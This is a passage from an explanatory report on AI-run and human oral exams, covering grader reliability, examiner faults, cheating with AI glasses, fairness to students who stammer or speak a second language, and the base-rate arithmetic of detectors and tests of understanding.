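| Scores on which all three models agreed, before and after revising | 29%, 74% | 49%, 86% |
| Krippendorff's alpha, before and after revising | 0.52, 0.86 | 0.65, 0.90 |
| Grading cost per exam | $0.29 | about $0.96 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between graders, corrected for chance. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the graders' scores had nothing to do with the students. An alpha of 0.52 means the models disagreed 48% as much as they would by chance, and 0.86 means they disagreed 14% as much. Researchers conventionally treat 0.80 as good agreement.

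A $99 monthly subscription covered all the speaking time. Grading cost more in spring mainly because Ipeirotis and Rizakos used a more expensive model to combine the scores. If a course exceeded the subscription's limit, a half-hour exam would cost about $3.40. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that two human graders at $25 an hour would cost about $21 per student.

The system sends an exam to a person when the Claude and GPT-5 totals differ by more than one point, or when Gemini's total is more than two points from the midpoint of the other two. In spring 2026 this rule flagged one of the 37 students, about 3%.

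The grade covers more than the student's understanding of her own work. About half the questioning is about a case from the course, and one of the five scores is for communication. A teacher who doubts that a student understands her project should read the project part of the transcript separately.

### What broke in the first exams

The most damaging fault was that the agent asked several questions at once. In one turn, it asked who the user was, what decision the product would change, what the main metric was, and what second metric might suffer. In late 2025, 31% of its question turns contained more than one question, although its instructions forbade this. For the spring, Ipeirotis and Rizakos added a program that detected such turns and made the model rewrite them, which reduced the share to 11%. They also told the graders to mark only the parts a student had answered. This is fair to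 students who forget a question, but it also rewards those who choose to answer only the easiest one.

The agent also interrupted students while they were thinking. The voice service treated five seconds of silence as a sign of trouble, so the agent would ask, "Are you there?" Raising the limit to 15 seconds didn't stop the interruptions, and Ipeirotis and Rizakos now plan to use 30. When students asked to hear a question again, the agent often rephrased it in a way that changed its meaning.

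Ipeirotis and Rizakos found another fault only when they counted the cases. They had told the agent to pick one of the eight at random, but it chose Zillow in 6 of the first 7 exams. After they removed Zillow, it chose predictive policing in 14 of the next 22, when a fair draw would have picked it about 3 times. Students who took the exam early could have told their friends which case to prepare. In spring, an ordinary program drew the case instead, and no case came up more than 8 times in 37 exams.

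Anyone building an AI examiner could fix many other problems the same way, by letting the model conduct the conversation and having ordinary code enforce the rules.

### Why agreement between graders is not enough

The rise in alpha is a little less impressive than it looks, because the three models formed their first opinions independently and revised them after reading one another's. People who confer also end up agreeing more, whether or not they are right. Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that the models may have anchored on one another, but they think the revisions show real reasoning because they cite the transcript. They would learn more by running the whole procedure twice on the same transcripts and comparing the final grades.

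Graders could also agree perfectly on the wrong grades. If three graders all gave marks for length, they would agree closely and overrate a student who rambles. An audit that starts only when graders disagree would never catch this. At Bar-Ilan, students who typed more did get higher oral scores, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.44, although students who know more also tend to have more to say. At NYU, the student with the shortest exam in the first group, which lasted nine minutes, got the highest grade.

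There is little evidence from NYU that the grades are valid, meaning that they match what students understand. Claude's and GPT-5's grades agreed almost perfectly, while Gemini's were higher, so dropping Gemini would have raised alpha. But when the instructor and a teaching assistant graded all 36 exams from late 2025 themselves, the instructor's grades came closest to Gemini's. The instructor accepted most of the stricter scores after reading the evidence Claude and GPT-5 gave for them, and may have been lenient because the course had taught some topics badly. But someone who changes a grade after reading the models' arguments is no longer an independent check on them. Ipeirotis and Rizakos say they have not shown the grades to be valid.

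The first group averaged 1.94 out of 4 on experimentation, which the course had covered only briefly. After the instructors gave it more class time, the second group averaged 2.70. This is an encouraging sign that the scores are not mostly noise, but the exam had also improved in the meantime, which may have contributed to the increase.

An audit at the University of Illinois found the kind of error that agreement can hide. Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, built a chat-based exam in which one AI agent talks to the student while a second, hidden agent uses a rubric to update the grade after every message and choose what the first should ask about next. Before using it with students, they tested it on simulated ones. They invented a scientific method for the test because a model playing an ignorant student tends to reveal knowledge of a real topic. The system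 passed all 619 automated checks.

It then graded 40 conversations in a class of 11 students, where the grades didn't count. After the semester, Challen and Zilles had the same model and one from a different company regrade the finished transcripts. Each matched the original grade only about a third of the time, but they matched each other 65% of the time. The live grader had given its top grade to 20 of the 40 conversations, and the outside model gave it to 2. The live grader had often credited students with ideas that came from the examiner's follow-up questions.

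Human examiners can easily do the same. If the teacher had asked whether the comparison villages' attendance would rise too, the student could have passed by saying yes. An examiner should start with open questions and give less credit for points the author makes only after a leading question. Challen and Zilles later added a simulated student that knows everything but offers only one fact per question, and the live grader gave it the top grade. They now plan to base final grades on a second reading of the whole transcript.

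They can't be sure the second reading is right either. When the two of them graded ten transcripts independently, they gave identical grades to six.

### How reliable human examiners are

Universities have used oral exams, or vivas, for centuries, and the research on them comes mostly from medicine. *Structured viva validity, reliability, and acceptability as an assessment tool* (Abuzied and Nabag, 2023) describes traditional vivas as subjective, with low validity and reliability. Structured vivas, in which examiners follow set questions and marking criteria, are meant to correct this.

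*Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam* (Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 102 studies of oral exams for medical and other health students. Structured exams had a median Cronbach's alpha of 0.75, so the parts of an exam agreed fairly well with one another. Agreement between examiners ranged from 0.47 to 0.82 on scales where 1 is perfect, and rose from 0.49 to 0.82 after standardization or training. An exam needed six to ten cases or examiners to reach a reliability of 0.80. The review pools very different exams, and half the studies had small samples, so a school can't assume its own exam will fall within these ranges.

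Small trials can also mislead. *Assessment consistency in special care dentistry* reports a negative coefficient for agreement between examiners, but the study had only two recorded performances. The coefficient compares differences between candidates with differences between examiners, and two candidates are too few to estimate how much candidates differ. A school testing its own examiners should have them mark many candidates of clearly different ability.

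A student's result can depend on who the examiner is. Challen and Zilles cite a study of a British clinical exam in which differences in strictness between examiners changed about one in 25 pass/fail results. An AI examiner removes this source of unfairness by applying the same standard to everyone, but any mistake in that standard affects the whole class.

Consistent marking also does little to make a student's scores consistent from one oral exam to the next. When Sarne and colleagues had their grading model score 50 transcripts five more times each, the scores hardly changed, with an agreement coefficient of 0.978. Yet the oral scores of students who sat two exams correlated at only 0.31. In a course of 628 students with human examiners, scores on two five-minute oral exams correlated at 0.34. Most of the variation comes from which questions a student gets, how well she does on the day,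 and how well she understands that particular exercise.

A standard formula shows how many exams it takes to average out such variation. If single exams correlate at *r*, the average of *k* exams has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* at 0.31, averaging two exams gives a reliability of 0.47 and averaging nine gives 0.80, which fits the medical review's estimate of six to ten cases. But part of the variation isn't error, because the two Bar-Ilan exams covered different exercises, and a student can understand one and not the other. Averaging over a semester therefore measures something closer to general ability. A teacher who doubts one submission should ask more questions about it.

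### Testing understanding or guessing at authorship

*The Theoretical Foundation of Socratic Tests* (Mikhelson, 2026) and *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (Church, Drake and Harris, 2025) each describe an AI examiner. A student could easily confuse the two because both can question her about her essay in a typed chat and adapt to her answers, but they differ in what they conclude.

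Mikhelson's Socratic Test, developed at Northwestern University, measures how far a student's understanding goes. If she gets stuck, the examiner gives up to three increasingly specific hints, then supplies the missing fact so she can continue. The score for an answer depends on how demanding the question was and how well the answer connects ideas, and each hint lowers it. A 5-point question might earn 4 points after one hint and none once the examiner has supplied the fact.

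One version of the test also caps the points a student can earn on each topic at each level of difficulty, so that answering many easy questions can't make up for missing the hard ones. If the caps are 10 points each for basic, applied and advanced questions, a student who earns 18, 6 and 0 gets 10 + 6 + 0 = 16 points.

The instructor calibrates the grader by marking the 20 answers on which its confidence was lowest. The grader then scores 15 others, and the instructor says whether she agrees with each score. If she disagrees with at most one, the system grades the whole class. This is a fairly weak check. A grader whose scores she would reject 10% of the time has a 55% chance of passing at the first attempt, and one she would reject 20% of the time has a 17% chance. She also sees the proposed score before giving her opinion, which makes it easier to agree. She can still override any grade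 later, and students can appeal.

In spring 2026, one instructor used the test as a compulsory defence of a written critique about medical technology. Students had to understand both their critique and the paper it discussed, whether or not AI had written the critique. More than 80% of the 98 students surveyed across three courses agreed that the examiner understood their answers. Mikhelson doesn't report how well the scores match any other measure of students' understanding.

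Church and colleagues' viva simulator, by contrast, instructs a Gemini model to determine whether the student is "the genuine author of the submitted work". After four or five questions, the model writes a paragraph about her performance and rates its confidence that she is the author from 0 to 100. A human examiner receives the transcript and makes the final judgment.

The only demonstration had one participant, Drake himself, who defended an essay on debt forgiveness in the Gospels that he had written at Oxford in 2012. He answered well and drew a parallel with another religious rule that he said he had not used in the essay. The model's report included praise for this parallel and a confidence score of 95 that he was the author.

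Drake did write the essay, but his answers are much better evidence that he understands the subject than that he is the author. Another New Testament scholar could have read the essay that morning and drawn the same parallel. The parallel wasn't in the essay, so drawing it doesn't show that Drake remembered writing the essay. Church and colleagues didn't test anyone who hadn't written the essay, so nobody knows whether such a person would also have scored 95.

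The simulator would be wrong about two people from the earlier examples for the same reason. It would probably give the hydrologist a high authorship score, although a model wrote her English text. The doctoral student would probably get a low score, although she typed her methods section herself.

Answering well raises the chance that someone wrote the work, but often not by much. Suppose half the students in a class of 100 wrote their own essays, and the other half had a model write them and then studied the result. If 45 of the first half and 30 of the second answer well, a student who answers well has a 60% chance of being the author, up from 50% before the exam.

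Even an exam meant to test understanding is easily mistaken for a test of authorship. Ipeirotis told Gecker that his exam checks whether students know what their team did, but also asks, "Did you outsource everything to AI?" A student who outsourced everything and then learned it thoroughly would pass. The competitive programming course likewise uses the same interview questions to try to confirm both understanding and authorship.

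Sarne and colleagues handle this better by recording authorship separately, as advice to staff that never affects the grade. Their examiner looks for details that only someone who had worked on the code would know, so a student can get an answer wrong and still sound like the code's author. This helps with a nervous student who did her own work, but less with one who spent an evening going through AI-written code line by line, since she would know the same details.

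Church and colleagues could fix most of the problem by changing the end of their instructions. The model could list which parts of the essay the student explained, which follow-up questions she failed and what she added, without estimating who wrote the essay. An examiner who also needs to know who wrote it could ask to see her drafts.

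## How tests of understanding pass and fail the wrong people

Even an examiner who asks only about understanding will sometimes pass an author who doesn't understand the work (a false negative) and sometimes fail one who does (a false positive). For exams, the terms "false pass" and "false failure" are easier to keep apart. Strict time limits, surprise questions and bans on devices can reduce false passes, but they can also cause false failures.

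### Rehearsing with an AI tutor

The student who had a chatbot write her bus report could then have it quiz her on the report every evening for two weeks. Nobody knows how many students prepare like this. It usually breaks no rule, and supervising the exam doesn't prevent it because the rehearsal happens beforehand.

Ipeirotis and Rizakos see no harm in it, because they hold that a student who can handle any follow-up question has learned the material. This is almost true by definition, but an exam can show only that the student answered the few follow-ups she was asked.

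Suppose there are 60 reasonable questions about the report, and the student has prepared for 45 of them. If the teacher picks four at random, the student has a 31% chance of getting only questions she prepared for. With eight questions, the chance is 8%. Passing her would be only a small mistake in either case, because she can answer three quarters of the questions. It would be a worse mistake if the questions she can't answer included the one about the paved road, which could explain the whole 11%. The teacher should therefore start with the questions that could overturn the conclusion. Students will expect these questions and prepare for them, which is good.

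The student may forget what she rehearsed, though. On the day of the exam she can say why ignoring the villages would make the confidence interval too narrow, because she practised the answer that morning. A month later she may remember only the word "clustering". The teacher can check by returning to the subject later in the course and asking about a new case, such as whether the same problem would arise if a school gave free breakfasts to some classes and not to others. The student needs to understand the idea to answer this, and the sentence she memorized won't help much. A second conversation takes time but doesn't make the test less secure.

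Whether it is an error to pass a student who has rehearsed well depends on what the institution is rewarding. If a course teaches students to evaluate a public service, a student who learned to do so from a chatbot has met the course's aim. But a doctorate rewards original research, and harder questions can't show that the candidate did it, so the examiners would also need to see notebooks and drafts.

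A student may be able to defend every choice in the bus report without being able to design a study herself. If the course certifies that students can design one, the teacher could give her a new question and twenty minutes to sketch a design.

### Live help from AI

Students who get answers from AI during an exam may learn nothing. In CQUniversity's *Smart glasses make students better cheats*, Ken Purnell, an education researcher in Australia, says that learning relies on the effort of recalling and applying knowledge, and that students who bypass that effort form weaker memories. A student makes that effort when a chatbot quizzes her, but not when she repeats an answer from an earpiece.

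Deakin University's *The exam hall may not save assessment from AI* (2026) warns that AI glasses and other wearables could soon undermine both written and oral exams. AI glasses can take in a question and show the wearer an answer, and they often look like ordinary glasses.

The best official figures come from school exams in England. Ofqual's *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level summer 2025 exam series* counts 5,025 proven cases of student malpractice, 44.3% of them involving phones or other communication devices. About 0.3% of all students received a penalty for malpractice of any kind. These figures include only detected cases and don't show how many students used AI. The true rate would be about 3% if invigilators caught one cheat in ten, and about 15% if they caught one in fifty.

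So far there are only scattered reports of cheating in exams with AI glasses. *AI glasses are aiding cheating in exams. Test-obsessed Asia is ground zero* (Liu, 2026) describes South Korea's first two reported cases, both in May 2026, in an English test that employers often use in hiring. In Taiwan, proctors noticed a medical school applicant staring oddly at the exam paper, and an inspection showed that the applicant's glasses were giving off heat. *Guangdong university punishes students for using smart glasses to cheat in exams* (Global Times, 2026) reports cases involving several students at a Chinese university, though some had other devices.

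In Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026), Thomas Corbin, who studies assessment at Deakin, calls most of the known cases of cheating with AI glasses "just happenstance", meaning that someone happened to notice or a classmate told. CQUniversity's *Unis are going back to in‑person exams* reports that there is no robust Australian data on cheating with smart devices. The true rate is therefore unknown, and for oral exams there isn't even a count of discovered cases.

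How much supervision helps depends on what the supervisor controls. Challen and Zilles ran one of their typed exams under a proctor on locked-down university computers, which stops students from passing the questions to a chatbot on the same machine but not from using smart glasses to read the screen. For China's college entrance exam in June 2026, the authorities required staff to check all glasses. In England, Ofqual's chief regulator welcomed a ban on phones anywhere on school premises because it makes the rule against phones in exams easier to enforce, according to Government Technology's *Cheating in exams with tech poses growing threat, warns Ofqual*.

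A recording made at home is much weaker. Students at New York University filmed themselves during the AI-run exam, partly to discourage outside help. Ipeirotis and Rizakos concede that live coaching is "not fully preventable", and that neither the transcript nor the video would expose a fluent student who repeated coached answers naturally. Whispering from behind the camera is riskier, but may also go unnoticed.

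Examiners might try to spot live help by its side effects, such as a pause before every answer, eyes fixed on one point, or a sudden change of style. One of the AI graders at Illinois, without being asked to, noted a "marked register shift" between a student's casual messages and polished answers. But a student who stammers also pauses, and one working in a second language may have polished phrases for the technical parts and none for small talk. These signs can justify another question, but not an accusation. Ideally, the question would require the student to draw or calculate something in front of the examiner.

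Checking everyone's glasses and ears before the exam is fairer than watching some people more closely during it. But AI glasses can also translate for international students and help people who have trouble hearing, as Corbin points out in Times Higher Education's *‘No defence’ against wearable AI in exams, researchers warn*. A university that bans them should therefore provide captions on its own screen or a human interpreter, and tell students in advance to bring ordinary glasses.

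Corbin suggests that universities might have to stop holding exams. That seems premature for an oral exam in a small room, where the examiner can inspect the student's glasses beforehand. It is more reasonable for exams that students take at home.

### Substitutes and outside experts

A student could also have someone else take the exam. At New York University in late 2025, students gave the AI examiner their name and ID, which a substitute could have learned. In spring 2026, students received personal links, but a student can forward a link. The video is better evidence of who took the exam, if somebody compares the face with a photograph. Ipeirotis and Rizakos discuss rehearsal, live coaching and hidden helpers, but don't estimate how often students use substitutes, and there seems to be no good count for oral exams elsewhere.

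Substitution is the easiest false pass to prevent in person. A teacher who knows her students will notice a stranger, and staff at a journal or on a large course can check photo ID. But everyone has to travel, which is a burden for an author in another country.

Experts who had no part in the work are harder to deal with, because they aren't impersonating anyone and may break no exam rules. A laboratory head who only added their name to a paper could probably answer most questions about it. In greCAPTCHA's trial, a professor who studies neuroscience and cognition scored 55 out of 100 on the background questions about a medical physics paper, partly by remembering undergraduate work. Participants averaged 42 on background questions about their own papers.

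As with rehearsal, this is a false pass only if the institution wants to credit the work. An examiner who cares about credit can watch for answers that explain what people in the field usually do but not why this team did it. She can also give less weight to background questions and ask what the team tried and abandoned. But honest authors forget abandoned attempts, so asking about them can cause false failures. Records made during the work are safer evidence.

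### When hesitation looks like ignorance

*In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn't competence* (Hurst, 2026) argues that the way universities now mark oral exams will penalize people who stammer, about 1% of adults. Marking schemes often reward "confident delivery" or a "prompt and concise response". During a silent block, a speaker knows the word but can't get it out because of a physical difference in how they produce speech. An examiner may mistake the silence for a gap in knowledge, or think the student is waiting for an AI to answer.

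Hurst doubts that the usual remedy, 25% extra time, works. It would turn a ten-minute defence into twelve and a half minutes, which neither resolves a block nor removes the pressure of speaking to an examiner. He also opposes excusing these students from oral exams, because that would deprive them of speaking practice and suggest that the university expects less of them.

Among other changes, he wants universities to remove delivery from the marking criteria unless a programme explicitly assesses public speaking as a professional standard. This takes little effort and doesn't make the test less secure, because a hidden AI can supply smooth delivery at least as easily as good reasoning. According to Wright and Ji, the London School of Economics already distinguishes delivery from reasoning. Yang Yang, who works there, told them, "What we want to assess is how they think." But Wright and Ji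 point out that students still have to speak to show how they think, so removing delivery from the criteria doesn't fully remove its influence on the marks.

Students who process questions slowly can also fail despite understanding the work. A student may need twenty seconds to work out that bus passengers from the comparison villages would shrink the estimate, and then explain it perfectly. If the examiner moves on after ten, the transcript will contain no answer. At New York University, only 40% of the first group surveyed and 56% of the second agreed that they had enough time to think.

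A typed exam solves only part of this. In the greCAPTCHA interviews, 12 of the 31 participants remarked on typing, and Payan and colleagues identified time pressure in 20 accounts. One participant said the exam tested knowledge of the paper but also "my ability to info-dump about it". Another spent half the 15 minutes on the first question.

People working in a second language have to find the answer and the words at the same time. Before the first exam at New York University, several students worried that the system wouldn't understand their accents. Afterwards, one international student said the difficulty had been "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English". The hydrologist who writes her notes in Portuguese might have the same trouble if a journal questioned her aloud in English. In 2023, AI detectors wrongly flagged second-language writers more often than native speakers, so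 replacing a detector with an oral exam may burden the same people in a different way.

### Stress and the sense of fairness

The New York students answered a voluntary survey after the exam but before they knew their grades.

| | Late 2025 (30 students) | Spring 2026 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Found it more stressful than a written exam | 83% | 63% |
| Agreed that the examiner felt fair | 33% | 56% |
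| Felt comfortable speaking to an AI | 23% | 44% |
| Agreed that it tested their actual understanding | 70% | 66% |

The improvement came after Ipeirotis and Rizakos fixed several faults, including the stacked questions. They had cloned the original voice from a professor's conference speech, and students in the first group found it aggressive; one wrote, "Make it less mean." Switching to a calmer voice ended those complaints without weakening security. With so few students, though, the changes in stress and perceived fairness could each be due to chance (p is about 0.07 for both).

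Inexperience with oral exams doesn't seem to fully explain the stress. More than four fifths of the students had never taken one, but all nine who had taken one found the AI exam more stressful than a written exam. Students in other courses have responded better to oral exams. Ohmann and Novak (2025), in *A Multi-Institutional Assessment of Oral Exams in Software Courses*, report that students in classes of about 20 viewed their oral exams favourably. *Student Emotional Response to Oral Assessments in Computing and Mathematics* found more positive than negative emotions overall in five introductory courses that held remote oral exams during the pandemic. Challen and Zilles also cite research on programming courses with hundreds of students, in which teaching assistants ran the exams and stress fell after the first one.

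These studies asked different questions of different students, so they don't show that human examiners are less stressful. Some people may find human examiners more stressful. A few New York University students with accommodations for anxiety volunteered that the AI examiner was less stressful than their usual exams.

A stressful exam doesn't necessarily produce wrong scores. *Effects of Oral Exams on Entry-Level STEM Mathematics Students* (Pampel, 2026) compared students who took oral exams with students assessed in the traditional way, and found no significant difference in their results. The sample was small, and even in a large one, equal averages could hide a problem. If an exam lowered anxious students' scores by five points and raised those of an equal number of confident students by five, the average would stay the same.

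### Missing measurements of group differences

The evidence that oral formats fail the wrong people consists mostly of sound arguments and individual complaints. Ipeirotis and Rizakos say they haven't checked whether scores are equally trustworthy across groups of students. Payan and colleagues report that three participants raised concerns about language or reading speed, but don't compare scores by first language or disability. The research on large programming courses that Challen and Zilles cite found positive experiences across demographic groups, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the marks were accurate.

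The trials so far are also far too small to show whether students who stammer score differently. If 1% of students stammer, the 73 who took the New York exam probably included one such student or none. A study would need about 32 students who stammer to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of half a standard deviation, even with a very large comparison group. Finding that many by chance would require examining around 3,200 students, so researchers would do better to recruit students who stammer directly.

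Groups can differ in how well they understand their work, so a difference in scores wouldn't be enough to show that a test is unfair. To check for unfairness, researchers could have every student defend one assignment aloud and another in supervised writing, in random order. Suppose students who stammer averaged 58 aloud and 70 in writing, while the others averaged 69 and 71. Students who stammer would score 12 points lower aloud than in writing, and the others only 2 points lower, so the oral format would be lowering the scores of students who stammer by about 10 points for reasons unrelated to their understanding.

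Until someone runs such a study, nobody can know how large the penalty is for any of these groups or how many marks to add to correct for it, so changing the test conditions is safer.

### Old papers and other people's parts

An author can also fail because they have moved on from the work. One greCAPTCHA participant had left their research area for industry and scored 32 on their own paper. Another, who scored 51, said that two years and several projects had passed between finishing the work and its acceptance. But the professor, who hadn't read their own paper in 12 years, scored 59, above the average of 50. Three people are too few to show how fast understanding fades, but the professor's score suggests that a test can detect understanding after an author has forgotten many of the details, at least if they have stayed in research.

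An author who has forgotten which cutoff the paper used but can still explain why it needed one has probably forgotten only the detail. The editor can let her reread the paper before the exam and then ask mainly about reasons. If she says that a colleague ran the regression, the editor should ask the colleague about it.

### Adjustments and what they cost

Most false failures leave a sign an examiner can look for, and most adjustments give at least a small advantage to someone who doesn't understand the work.

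| Cause of the failure | Sign | Adjustment | Cost in security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stammering | Blocks and pauses, but sound reasoning in what the author says or writes | Ignore delivery; let her type some or all answers in the room | Small if the institution controls the computer |
| Slow processing | Correct answers that come late; the last questions left blank | Let her set the pace; ask fewer questions | More time to get hidden help; a smaller sample of her knowledge |
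| Second language | A correct diagram or calculation with a halting explanation | Show each question in writing; allow a dictionary or an interpreter | An interpreter could improve the answer |
| Anxiety | A poor start and a good finish, or much better answers in practice | A practice run without marks | Shows everyone what to prepare for |
| Old work | Good reasons, forgotten details | Time to reread the work | The same time for someone who never wrote it |
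| A co-author's part | Strong answers on her own part, and the name of the person who did the rest | Send the question to that person | She can avoid a few things she ought to know |
| Grading error | A specific answer that a second marker accepts | Have a person mark every failure again | A kind marker may pass a vague answer |

A written option is the most useful of these adjustments, and its security depends almost entirely on where the student uses it. In a supervised room, it is about as secure as any other supervised exam. At home, cheating is easier in a text exam than in a spoken one, because the student can copy the question out and paste an answer in. Challen and Zilles suggest using unsupervised chats for practice and supervised ones for credit.

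Hurst prefers recorded presentations followed by a short exchange of written or delayed questions, and says that this still protects against AI. I doubt it, because a student could have a model write both the script and the replies. The format would work well for feedback, or for credit if the student answered the questions under supervision and in whatever form suits her.

The university also has to decide who may choose the written option. If it requires a diagnosis, it will exclude people who don't have one, including most of those whose only difficulty is working in a second language. Letting everyone choose the written option avoids this and doesn't weaken the exam, as long as there are enough supervised seats.

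Ipeirotis and Rizakos want students to be able to change the pace of an exam, not just get extra minutes, and to choose the examiner's voice and speaking rate. Longer pauses would also suit a student who is secretly getting help. But hurrying the exam does little to stop a student whose device answers in seconds, and it harms honest students. It makes more sense to check for devices first and then give everyone time to think.

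Several sources support practice runs. Ipeirotis and Rizakos consider an ungraded one necessary before exams like theirs are used more widely. Hannah Lavery of the Open University told Wright and Ji that introducing an oral exam as an isolated, high-stakes event "does our students a disservice". *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites evidence that practising with an AI partner improves second-language learners' speaking and lowers their anxiety. Those learners were practising a language, so the benefit may be smaller for someone defending a regression.

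The same practice also helps the student who delegated her report, as in the rehearsal at the start of this section. That is acceptable in a course, because practice mostly makes her learn. It would be a bigger problem for a journal that uses an exam to decide who deserves credit for a discovery. The journal could limit practice to an unrelated sample paper, so that authors get used to the format without seeing questions about their own work.

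Finally, institutions shouldn't wait for authors to complain about wrong marks. At New York University, students disliked getting questions of differing difficulty, but only two asked for a new grade, and neither got one. The small number of requests doesn't show that the grades were correct, because people who doubt their own understanding are unlikely to appeal, even when they are right. One greCAPTCHA participant who did badly on a paper close to their own field suspected that the paper was flawed, and then wondered, "Am I misunderstanding my field?"

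A person should therefore re-mark every failure without knowing the first mark. Human markers need checking too. Challen and Zilles cite a study in which 28 graders of programming assignments shared a rubric and still agreed hardly better than chance. Ipeirotis and Rizakos add that teachers easily give their own students credit for things they know the students understood but didn't show in the exam. A second marker who has never met the author avoids this, but she also needs to know the subject well enough to recognize a correct answer that the rubric left out.

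## Reading a result and deciding what to do

A teacher or editor who gets a flag needs to know how likely it is to be right. That depends on the check's error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all submissions that have the problem she is looking for.

### A thousand texts and a detector

Suppose a university runs 1,000 essays through a detector. The university lets students use a model to reword their own writing, but not to write the essay.

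| Kind of text | Number (assumed) | Share flagged (measured) | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 500 | 0% | 0 |
| Student's own text, reworded by AI | 200 | 80% | 160 |
| Fully AI | 150 | 97% | 146 |
| Fully AI, then humanized | 150 | 4% | 6 |
| All | 1,000 | | 312 |

About half of the flagged students (160 of 312) had broken no rule. The detector correctly flagged 152 students who had broken one and missed another 148, nearly all of whom had used a humanizer. The lack of a flag is weak evidence of innocence, because models wrote 22% of the unflagged essays, compared with 30% of all the essays.

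If the university banned rewording too, all 312 flags would be right, although the detector would be exactly the same.

The measured rates come from different studies and versions of Pangram. Karr and colleagues measured the 80% and 4% with version 3.2 on recent abstracts, and Desai and colleagues measured the 0% and 97% with version 4.1 on a wider range of texts. On abstracts from 2013–15, version 3.2 flagged none of the originals, 64% of the reworded ones, 97% of the fully AI ones and 1.5% of humanized AI text. At those rates, it would flag 277 essays, a little under half of them reworded. Neither study measured all four rates on student essays. If version 4 catches 98.8% of humanized text, as its developer claims, and the table's other rates hold, the detector would flag 454 essays, and the share that were only reworded would fall to 35%.

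The rate of zero false flags may not hold for new writing either. Pangram 4.1 misclassified 4% of texts in which people wrote up a model's ideas in their own words. If all 500 students who wrote their own text had brainstormed with a chatbot first, that rate would add 20 false flags.

A stricter cutoff would barely help students who only reworded their text. When Karr and colleagues raised Pangram's cutoff from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of reworded abstracts flagged fell only from 85% to 80%. Which labels count as a flag can matter more. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero wrongly flagged very few of them when the researchers counted only its "AI" label. Its false positive rate rose about tenfold when they also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident results.

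### A thousand authors and a test of understanding

Suppose a journal tests 1,000 authors, 100 of whom don't understand their papers. The test catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 20% of the other 900. It flags 90 + 180 = 270 authors, and only a third of the flags are right.

Of these inputs, only the 20% false positive rate was measured, in greCAPTCHA's trial with 31 researchers. The 90% detection rate is an assumption, but a plausible one. Payan and colleagues got an AUC of 0.934 without the multiple-choice questions, and a test with that AUC would catch about 90% at a 20% false positive rate if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The 10% base rate is also an assumption. It could be far higher in some courses, since about a third of the beginners in the 2021 programming study struggled to explain their own code.

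The same bell curves show what happens when the journal changes the cutoff or the base rate changes:

| Cutoff | Right flags if 1% don't understand | If 10% don't | If 30% don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 20% | 4% | 33% | 66% |
| Catches 68%, wrongly flags 5% | 12% | 60% | 85% |
| Catches 42%, wrongly flags 1% | 30% | 82% | 95% |

A journal that wants its flags to be right can use the last cutoff, but it will miss more than half of the authors who don't understand their papers. No cutoff works well if only 1% of authors are in that group.

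Detectors have the same problem. In *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026) imagine a conference with 20,000 submissions and a detector that catches 80% of rule-breakers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 5% of authors break the rule, the detector flags 800 rule-breakers and 190 innocent authors. If only 1% break it, the detector flags 160 rule-breakers and 198 innocent authors. If the conference then loosened the cutoff until the detector wrongly flagged 5% of innocent authors, 990 of them would be flagged alongside the 160 rule-breakers.

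Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia want conferences to decide, before they see any cases, what rate of false accusations they will tolerate. This is good advice, because an editor who already suspects someone will find it easy to justify a looser cutoff. But the actual rate may differ from the one an institution chooses. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) set a detector's cutoff on English text to wrongly flag 5% of human writing. The same cutoff wrongly flagged almost 12% of human texts in Spanish. A university should test its cutoff on work its own students wrote under supervision before it relies on the vendor's reported error rate.

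### Using a detector to choose whom to question

Questioning all 1,000 authors for ten minutes each would take 167 hours, while questioning only the 312 whom the detector flags would take 52 hours. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how the 100 authors who don't understand their work are spread over the four kinds of text, which nobody has measured.

Suppose 25 of 100 authors wrote unassisted, 15 had a model reword their text, 30 submitted plain AI text and 30 submitted humanized AI text. The detector would flag 42 of the 100, and the questions would catch 38 of those 42.

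| Who gets questioned | Interviews | Caught, out of 100 | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 90 | 180 |
| Authors the detector flags | 312 | 38 | 54 |
| Authors drawn at random | 312 | 28 | 56 |

For the same number of interviews, the detector finds only ten more people than random selection would. It flags none of the 25 unassisted authors for an interview, so the doctoral student who typed her own methods section would never have to explain her statistical test.

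The result could easily be worse. If 50 of the 100 students had used a humanizer, while 25 still wrote without AI, 10 reworded AI text and 15 submitted it unchanged, screening with the detector would catch only 22, fewer than the lottery. Students would also soon learn that using a humanizer gets them out of the interview.

Requiring flags from both checks before acting may protect innocent authors little more than requiring one, if the checks tend to go wrong for the same people. For example, someone writing in a second language has more reason to let a model reword her English, which a detector may flag, and more trouble explaining her work under time pressure.

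In this example, which uses invented numbers, one author in five writes in a second language, and all the authors understand their work. The detector wrongly flags 50% of the second-language writers, and 30% of them wrongly fail the questions. For the other authors, those rates are 10% and 15%. Then 15% of the second-language writers suffer both errors, compared with 1.5% of the others, so second-language writers make up about 71% of the authors who suffer both. Karr and colleagues warn that detectors put multilingual students at risk, but they didn't test any such group, so the real figures are unknown.

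If a teacher uses a detector to choose whom to question, the examiner shouldn't know who was flagged. An examiner who has seen "100% AI" may mistake an ordinary pause for proof of AI use.

### Questioning everyone briefly, or a random sample

A teacher with 120 students and ten hours could give each student five minutes, or pick 24 at random and give them 25 minutes each.

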